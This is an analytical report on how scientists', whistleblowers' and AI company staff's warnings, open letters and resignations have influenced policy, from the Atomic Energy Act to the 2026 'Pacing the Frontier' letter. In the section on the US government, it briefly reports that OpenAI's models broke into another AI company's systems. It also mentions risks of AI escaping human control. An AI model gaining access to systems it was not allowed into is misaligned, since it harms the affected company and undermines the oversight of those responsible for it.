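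The scientists needed a bill of their own, because opposition alone would have left the Manhattan Project running and the army in charge. Senator Brien McMahon introduced one on 20 December 1945, after his committee held hearings with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. The act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave a commission of five civilians control over atomic research and production.

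According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the first version of the act represented the scientists' views and strongly emphasized openness, but last-minute changes added harsh punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. A spy case in February 1946 had helped the supporters of secrecy. The Senate also added a military liaison committee. The scientists' larger aim, international control, had failed by early 1947, with neither Washington nor Moscow willing to give way on whether disarmament or inspection should come first.

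This is still about as strong a case of influence on a law as any in history. The scientists' campaign came before Truman changed his mind, their objections matched the changes in the bill, and one of them took part in the drafting. But it also helped that Hiroshima had made the subject public and the scientists famous, that the war was over, and that the administration had sent its bill to Congress without the usual review by other agencies. None of this was true in July, so the comparison cannot show how much the lobbying alone achieved. The scientists did not need to be unanimous, since Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi had all found the May-Johnson bill acceptable.

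### Linus Pauling and the test ban

Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was an outside expert. He had turned down work on the bomb because he was too busy, so he had never handled classified material and was free to speak later, according to *Linus Pauling* (Abrams, 2000). In May 1957 he wrote an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, and two thousand American scientists signed it within two weeks. The petition he submitted to the United Nations on 13 January 1958 carried his name and 9,234 others, according to Oregon State University's archives. The total eventually reached 11,021.

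Linus Pauling suffered for his campaign against nuclear testing. The State Department had already restricted his travel in the early Cold War, and Caltech's trustees had him removed as head of its chemistry division. Papers Past's *Anti-Test Campaign* records that in June 1960 he refused to tell a Senate subcommittee who had helped collect signatures for his petition, because he expected the subcommittee to punish them. *Time* criticized the petition for not mentioning inspections, and Pauling for speaking of genetic harm with more certainty than the evidence then allowed.

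In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Gunnar Jahn, who chaired the Norwegian Nobel Committee, suggested that the treaty would not have come about then without the scientist Linus Pauling's tireless warnings of the danger. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), however, explains the treaty without mentioning Pauling.

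In their account, the Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, two years before the petition, and the two sides argued for years about inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both wanted to reduce tension. In July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted a ban that left out underground tests, which made inspections unnecessary, and the negotiators finished in ten days. President Kennedy then won over the US military by promising vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

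This account also includes public fear of fallout among the reasons President Eisenhower endorsed a test ban in 1957 and both governments wanted an agreement after Cuba. Sources of that fear included Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test that, according to the Nuclear Museum, caused the country's worst radiological disaster. In 1959, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern states, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Pauling helped people understand what such findings meant, so he probably contributed to the pressure for a ban, though nobody can say how much.

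Abrams reports that Pauling sent Khrushchev a draft treaty strikingly similar to the final one, apparently around the time of a visit to Moscow in November 1961. The similarity is at best weak evidence that Pauling influenced the treaty, because Kennedy and the British prime minister had already publicly proposed an atmospheric ban that September, which Khrushchev had rejected.

Pauling had asked for an end to all tests, but the governments gave up only those that produced visible fallout, and testing continued underground for three decades. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban because it removed the part of the arms race that people could see. Campaigners who rely on a visible harm can lose the public's attention when a government fixes that harm but not the larger danger.

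### Recombinant DNA and a rule without a statute

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, or that would join the DNA of animal viruses to material that multiplies in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider issuing guidelines for the research. The signers were leaders in the field, and some of them were postponing their own work.

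About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if laboratories matched their physical and biological safeguards to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous should wait. The NIH issued similar guidelines in June 1976. Grant recipients had to follow them, but companies using their own money did not.

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to extend the rules to everyone. Many biologists, including some who had supported the moratorium, lobbied against them, and none became law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass an ordinance covering laboratories such as Harvard's. As experience accumulated, the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had harmed public health. Most biologists concluded that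 the original fears had been too great, though the safeguards may have helped prevent harm.

The request succeeded partly because it covered only specific experiments, included a way to resume them, and went to an agency that could act without Congress. It also suited the scientists, who kept control over how their field was regulated, so the case gives some support to the suspicion that experts ask for rules to avoid stricter ones.

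Supporters of pacing AI often cite Asilomar, but frontier developers, unlike the scientists at Asilomar, do not depend on a public agency for their money. Berg thought his approach depended on acting early, while scientists at publicly funded institutions still led the research. He wrote that it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

### Jeffrey Wigand and the cigarette companies

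Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson until it fired him in 1993. In a November 1995 court deposition and a television interview, he alleged that the company knew nicotine was addictive, manipulated its effect and had lawyers edit scientific records. CBS first withheld the interview for fear of a lawsuit, then broadcast it in February 1996. Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the company sued him for breaking it. It also gave journalists a thick dossier of accusations about his private life, many of which *The Wall Street Journal* found to be unsupported.

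The best documents came from Merrell Williams rather than Wigand. Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of pages, which reached Stanton Glantz, a medical researcher in San Francisco, in 1994. In one of them, from 1963, the company's general counsel called nicotine addictive. Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in July 1995, before Wigand's deposition. Jurors could then compare what the company had told the public with what it had written in private, whatever they thought of Wigand's character.

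Wigand was not promoting a bill, and he did not start the state lawsuit or the federal investigation that he assisted. Mississippi had sued the tobacco industry in May 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was investigating nicotine by then. Wigand became a confidential adviser to the FDA and a witness for Mississippi. In November 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising.

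Congress took much longer. The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it that authority. Congress did so in 2009. By then there had been an election, decades of medical research and years of lawsuits, and Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the bill. Smaller rivals complained that the bill's advertising limits would protect Philip Morris's market share. Critics of Anthropic now make a similar complaint about rules that it favours.

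### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research before leaving in 2021. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September, and she testified before a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. According to one slide, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that for 11 of the 12 problems in the same research, all except body image, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The research relied on users' own accounts, so it could not establish that Instagram had caused the harm.

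She asked for compulsory disclosure of company data, a specialised regulator, and legal liability for how algorithms rank posts. The outcome varied by jurisdiction.

The British government published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, before Frances Haugen went public as the Facebook whistleblower. She gave evidence to the parliamentary committee examining the draft that October, and the committee's December report cites her repeatedly. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. The legislation therefore did not originate with her, though she may have influenced its contents or made the debate more urgent.

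The European Commission proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020, before Haugen addressed a committee of the European Parliament in November 2021. The EU adopted the law in October 2022. It requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create and to give vetted researchers access to data. Haugen wanted similar measures, but both duties were already in the Commission's proposal, and the final text does not mention her.

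Frances Haugen got the most publicity in the United States, where the two senators who had led her hearing introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The senators introduced it again in May 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year. Congress did pass a law in 2025 against publishing intimate images without consent, but that law addresses a different problem from the one Haugen raised.

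State officials moved faster than Congress. A group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, and in October 2023 more than forty attorneys general sued its owner, Meta, over harm to young users. These outcomes fit the idea that insiders have more influence on a bill that already exists than on whether one passes. They also suggest that documents are more useful to prosecutors than to legislators, because prosecutors can act on them without first finding a majority.

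### What studies of whistleblowers have measured

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published the best-known systematic study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, in 2010. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had exposed 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

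Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where employees who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, they exposed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

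In a 2018 article in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Andrew Call and colleagues compared American enforcement actions for false financial reporting that involved a whistleblower with those that did not. The cases with whistleblowers were associated with larger penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for executives. Selection may explain part of this, because employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway.

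Both studies concern breaches of existing law, which a regulator or court can act on. An AI researcher who warns that a lawful activity could become catastrophic has no such authority to turn to. No comparable study appears to have measured how often employees' disclosures lead to new legislation, even outside AI.

### What the famous cases share

The cases can at least suggest which conditions are worth checking in AI.

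| Case | Internal documents | Visible harm beforehand | Narrow request | Organised lobbying for a law | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb's use, 1945 | No | No | Yes | No | None |
| Atomic Energy Act | No | Hiroshima | Yes | Yes | Statute within a year |
| Test ban | No | Fallout | No | Yes | Treaty, narrower than the request |
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | Yes | No, mostly against one | Conditions on grants |
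| Tobacco | Yes | Deaths from smoking | No | Yes | Settlement, then a statute in 2009 |
| Facebook | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Yes | British and EU laws, both already proposed |

No single condition was enough to change policy. Franck and his colleagues made a narrow request, but it failed because the few officials in charge had already decided. Internal documents played no part in the Atomic Energy Act, and in the tobacco case they were most useful in court. Visible harm and organised lobbying have the best record in the table, but this is weak evidence because there are only six cases and some entries are debatable.

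Documents may seem to make warnings more effective only because people are more likely to remember the cases that had them. Suppose 1,000 employees warn of a danger, 200 of them with documents, and one warning in 20 leads to a law whether or not there are documents. That makes 10 successes with documents and 40 without. If documents make a better story, historians might remember half of the first group and a tenth of the second, or five cases with documents and four without. Their readers would see documents in most of the successes and wrongly conclude that documents make a law more likely.

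Relying on famous cases distorts the sample in other ways too. Many people know of the Franck Report because the bombing of Hiroshima followed it, and officials could have kept it classified for decades. Wigand became the subject of a film, but employees whose fears prove groundless rarely do, and those whose managers listen and fix the problem may never become known outside the company. A fair estimate would require compiling a list of warnings before anyone knew how they would turn out.

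## Open letters on AI and what followed them

Each of the well-known open letters on AI has a date and a written request, so readers can compare what the signatories asked for with what governments and companies did over the next few months. Nobody could rewrite the request afterwards to fit the outcome. However, this comparison covers only the famous letters, and others no doubt went unnoticed.

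### The letters of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for more research into making AI systems reliable and beneficial, along with a long list of research questions. Several thousand people eventually signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. Musk gave the institute $10 million the month the letter came out, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, without needing any government's agreement.

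In July 2015 the institute released a second letter, which called for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. More than a thousand people had signed it by the launch. Governments had already begun informal talks about such weapons at the United Nations in 2014, and those talks have not produced a treaty. In September 2026, according to the institute, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating one.

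### The call for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made news around the world. It called on all AI developers to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments should impose it if companies could not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance.

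A longer list of requests to policymakers got much less attention. It included a dedicated regulator, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several charities. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories first saw the text when asked to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

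No frontier developer announced a pause. Sam Altman told an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, though he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk launched xAI in July.

Twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, published a reply, which MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023) dates to 17 April. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they rejected some of the "more alarmist statements" but agreed with what they called the core message, that AI needed significant political attention. They did not endorse a pause. They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build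 other products, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a world summit.

Lawmakers rarely leave such direct evidence that they read an open letter and answered it. The evidence that the letter produced the rules is weaker. The twelve wrote that the recent arrival of powerful AI had itself made them rethink their work, and EU governments had already added provisions on general-purpose AI to their own version of the Act in December 2022.

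### What the signatories wanted

Few of the signatories seem to have expected a pause either. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students writing for a course, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Their 143 emails received 37 responses, a rate of 26 per cent. They requested half-hour interviews and spoke to 21 of the respondents, while the others filled in online forms.

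None of the signatories interviewed was confident that a pause was realistic, and several thought it was the wrong step. Most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Those interviewed signed because they thought AI companies were moving too fast. Some hoped to give developers an excuse for being cautious, some wanted to prod regulators, and others wanted to alert the public.

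They agreed that AI needed significant regulation but disagreed on how much. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted OpenAI only to open its data and training methods to scrutiny, not to stop what it was doing. James Koppel thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4.

The study is small, has not been peer-reviewed, and over-represents MIT and people whom the institute had approached personally. The interviews also took place about a month after the letter was published, when it was already clear that no company would pause, and some respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they had hoped for a pause. But such reluctance does not easily explain Vardi's answer. A lawmaker who read the signatures as votes for a moratorium would have misunderstood many of them.

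Even the number of signatures is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec put it at over 50,000 within two months, while the Future of Life Institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The difference may be names the institute could not verify. In March 2023, it admitted that people had maliciously added other people's names to the list.

### The complaint about present harms

The letter cited work by some of its sharpest critics. Its first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell were former insiders who had led Google's AI ethics team and lost their jobs after a dispute over the paper.

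The four replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They supported some of the recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" directed attention to imaginary dangers while companies were already exploiting workers, taking vast amounts of data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They also thought such language made the machine seem responsible for harm instead of its builders. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

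In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also made the practical objection that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, argued that a pause on new models would do nothing about the harm from existing ones. For example, it would not help artists whose work companies had used without payment, but a tax on AI companies could.

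The Future of Life Institute answered that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power serious problems, and said it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. It suggested using a threshold based on total training computation to define which systems counted as more powerful.

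The institute was partly right, since the letter did include liability and watermarking. But its reply did not answer Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because the letter's main request was a pause that would have left every existing product on sale.

The two sides also agreed on more than their quarrel suggested. Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed shared the critics' worries about misinformation, job losses and corporate power. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) found that people in both camps blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. They attribute the disagreement partly to different views of how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard any attention to it as wasted. Researchers have since used survey experiments to test a separate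 question, whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other.

### One sentence and the Bletchley summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, but no leaders of Meta. The charity confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. By the next day, more than 350 scientists and industry leaders had signed, according to Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023).

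The three chief executives had not signed the pause letter, which would have stopped their companies' main work. In signing the new statement, they publicly admitted that their own industry might cause a catastrophe, an admission that a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to make. But the statement did not commit them to any action or to supporting any particular rule.

Officials' reactions are easiest to follow in Britain. In March 2023 the government published a "pro-innovation" plan that left AI to existing regulators. On the day of the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared it online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He told broadcasters that such reports would concern people and that he wanted to reassure them. About a week later,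 in Washington, he announced that Britain would host a world summit on AI safety.

Sunak spoke cautiously about the danger itself. When an interviewer at London Tech Week in June asked whether he believed in an existential risk, he talked first about jobs and misuse, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. He then mentioned risks that "some would call existential". Hassabis, who advised the government on AI, also spoke at the event.

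By October he was more direct. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered a week before the summit, he quoted the whole extinction sentence. He argued that the warning called for action partly because it came from insiders, saying that leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks".

The order of events supports only part of that explanation. The government had announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April, so the extinction statement cannot have prompted it, though the pause letter might have. Sunak had also met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in the week before they signed, so they warned him both in private and in public. Nobody outside those meetings can tell which warning mattered more. In April, members of the European Parliament had proposed a summit, and Sunak had his own reason to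 hold one because he wanted Britain to have a "leadership role" in regulating AI.

The statement very probably helped put extinction on the agenda of a government that had barely mentioned it in March, but it did not lead to a bill. In the same speech Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He told the public not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never materialise. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international panel of experts inspired by the one on climate change.

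The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several developers agreed to let governments test models before release, but the agreement was voluntary. Bengio, who had signed both of the 2023 letters, later chaired the international scientific report commissioned at the summit.

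### A ban with 134,000 signatures

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task, until most scientists agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing it. Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, signed the statement, but the heads of the frontier developers did not.

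By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter. No government imposed the ban in the months after publication, and no frontier developer gave up the goal. The number of signatures seems to have made little difference, perhaps because almost none of the signers could stop the work.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

*Pacing the Frontier*, which insiders released on 28 July 2026, had about a hundredth as many signatures, but they came from the companies themselves. It said that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It argued that society might therefore need the option to buy time, but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone and there was no way to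 slow everyone down together. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter gained signatures quickly. Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026) reported a thousand on the first day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 by that evening. The letter's website showed 1,171 on 29 July. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the AI commentator thezvi, gave 1,224 at about the same time.

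Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic signed. So did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google. John Schulman and Jan Leike, who both left OpenAI in 2024, signed while working at other companies. News reports did not name Altman or Hassabis among the prominent signatories, although both had recently called for an international body to set standards for advanced models, according to Metz and Ghaffary (2026), in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. xAI was the only company that thezvi found conspicuously missing.

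thezvi reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask of the share of each company's staff who signed. Trask counted names on the website on the first evening and took the size of each company from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

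These shares are rough. The staff figure for Google seems to cover only DeepMind, so the true share is lower if some signatories work elsewhere in the company. The totals also include salespeople and lawyers. Nobody has published how many employees the organisers approached, so it is unclear how many of the 96 per cent who didn't sign had declined to. thezvi notes that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known researchers signed.

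Anthropic's share was about three times OpenAI's and five times Google's. Anthropic's staff may have been more worried, but their chief executive had also signed, and according to Metz and Ghaffary, the company had already argued in June for a way to slow dangerous work or halt it temporarily, so the letter was close to company policy. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, said that agreement among bitter rivals was a warning worth attention. The signatures from OpenAI, Google and Meta are better evidence for his point than the larger number from Anthropic.

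Two companies endorsed the letter. Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded, writing that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.

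### Tools for slowing down, or slowing down

In 2023 the signatories asked developers to stop immediately, whereas in 2026 they asked a government to help make stopping possible. Peter Wildeford of the advocacy group AI Policy Network had spoken to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The letter does not list the tools, but the main one would presumably be a way to verify that a rival has slowed down. Suppose two developers would each slow down if the other did, but neither can see how much computing power the other is using to train models or how much of its research the other has automated. Each has reason to suspect that the other will cheat, so both carry on at full speed even though both would prefer to slow down. Outside inspection could change that, and it could be set up before anyone decides to slow down. Some of the experts Nolan consulted compared this to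 nuclear arms control, which also depends on verification.

People who disagree about whether to slow down can therefore sign the same text. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the world must coordinate to slow "a deadly race". Dean Ball, who leads a strategy team at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Schulman hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

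In thezvi's view, the drafters achieved this breadth deliberately. They separated preparation from action, used the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. He supports the letter and would have gone further himself, but he thinks a bolder text would have attracted fewer signatures.

That approach makes the letter vague, as Nolan also noticed. It has no deadline, no budget and no condition under which anyone would use the tools. The AI company staff who backed California's SB 1047 in 2024 had asked for one particular bill, so it was easy to see whether they got what they wanted. An administration could claim to have satisfied *Pacing the Frontier* by paying for a research programme and attending a conference. The companies could endorse the letter without changing their plans, so endorsing it shows less conviction than letting outsiders inspect their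 training runs would.

On 24 July, four days before the letter appeared, Nvidia and other large technology companies made a competing request, urging US policymakers not to ban open-source AI models, according to SiliconANGLE. Developers of such models, often called open-weight models, publish the numerical parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Stan pointed out that the call for pacing came days after the same companies had argued for openness.

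A government could accommodate both positions by leaving published models alone and slowing only the training of more advanced ones. But slowing the largest developers would achieve less if open-weight models came close to the frontier. Inspectors can watch a handful of companies with enormous data centres, but no one can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose limits, because it sells the chips on which developers train all kinds of models. The leading developers, in turn, might gain from limits on free models that compete with theirs.

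The US government was hard to persuade. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that in May President Trump postponed an order that would have created a voluntary government review of new models, because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Then, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Any later change in the government's attitude could be due more to that incident than to the letter.

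By late November the companies had signed the voluntary White House accord, but there was no new law. Amodei had argued for pacing AI development in his September essay. That is weak evidence of the letter's influence, because Anthropic had been making the same argument before the letter appeared.

### Letters to an employer

Employees who write to their own company, like those who demanded protection from retaliation in June 2024, are at least asking someone who can grant the request. Google's staff have twice asked the company to refuse military work, and it did so only once.

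Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse video from drones. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's part in it and to promise never to build technology for warfare. The number of signatories later rose to about 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but still allowed some military work.

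Before Google agreed to classified military work in 2026, more than 600 employees signed an open letter urging Pichai to reject it. According to Lau and Frame, the employees argued that the contract's broad wording left few enforceable limits on how the military could use Google's AI. In early May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google but not Anthropic, to put their systems on highly classified networks for "lawful operational use".

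The size of the protest is one possible explanation for the difference. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and more than twice as many by 2026, and the share who signed fell from nearly 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The dozen resignations in 2018 also showed managers that some staff would give up their jobs, and the company was then competing hard for a small number of AI researchers.

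But Google's position had also changed. In 2018 it could give up Project Maven without losing much, because the contract was small and the company had little other military business. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, so employees in 2026 had no published promise to hold it to. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. After Google withdrew from Maven, other contractors took over the work. In 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with seven other companies, so a refusal by Google would probably have changed little about the military's use of AI.

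## Resignations and disclosures by AI researchers

Researchers who resign from an AI company can speak more freely than current staff, but only as far as the agreements they signed allow. Resignations have had their clearest effect on those agreements. In May 2024 a journalist revealed contract terms that had stopped former OpenAI staff from criticising the company, and OpenAI withdrew them six days later. No AI resignation has an equally well-documented effect on how a company trains or releases its models.

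### Two departures from Google

Google and Timnit Gebru still disagree about whether she resigned. In late 2020, when she co-led the company's AI ethics team, managers told her to withdraw the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied with a list of conditions and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google could not meet them. Google answered that it accepted her resignation immediately, which she calls a dismissal.

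Gebru's disclosure was a research paper, published in March 2021, that readers could judge without trusting her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said it ignored too much relevant work. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest, and chief executive Sundar Pichai apologised for the distrust her exit had caused. In February 2021 Google promised to change how it handled sensitive departures and how it reviewed research papers. That same month, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

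Geoffrey Hinton left Google on good terms in May 2023. He was 75, had spent a decade at the company, and is not known to have given up any money by leaving. He released no documents and did not accuse Google of wrongdoing. He said he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked him and said the company remained committed to a responsible approach. Nothing at Google is known to have changed as a result. People took Hinton's warning seriously because he had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and he would have had that authority even if he had never worked for Google.

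### OpenAI's exit agreements

Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the company's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in mid-May 2024. Two days later, Leike said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had been short of computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share, which supports Leike's complaint about the shortage.

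Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike joined Anthropic on 28 May, so he could probably recover whatever he had lost by leaving. On the same day, OpenAI's board created a safety committee that included Altman. The committee may have been partly a response to the resignations, but OpenAI announced it along with the news that it had begun training its next major model, and nothing suggests that Leike's former colleagues got the computing power he had wanted for them.

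Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, left OpenAI at about the same time. She wrote that she had given notice a few hours before she heard that Leike and Sutskever were leaving, and that she shared their concerns. If her timeline is right, their departures did not prompt hers, and her decision counts as separate evidence, although all three had watched the same events at the same company.

Daniel Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI in April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. His departure had the largest consequences because of the papers OpenAI asked him to sign.

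1. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Once an employee had worked long enough for the units to vest, they appeared to belong to the employee.
2. The small print said that anyone who left had to sign a release within 60 days or lose even the vested units.
3. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and its confidentiality terms stopped people from revealing that they had signed one.
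4. OpenAI was not listed on a stock market, so staff could sell only in sales that the company arranged. It could exclude former employees from those sales, which would leave them with units they could not turn into money.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. The New York Times put the equity he risked at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. His refusal is the strongest costly signal among the AI resignations because he expected to lose a known and very large sum when he decided.

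Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Piper published company papers, some signed by Altman and other executives, which made his claim of ignorance harder to believe. According to those papers, OpenAI had given some departing staff only seven days to sign. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo no longer stood to lose his equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

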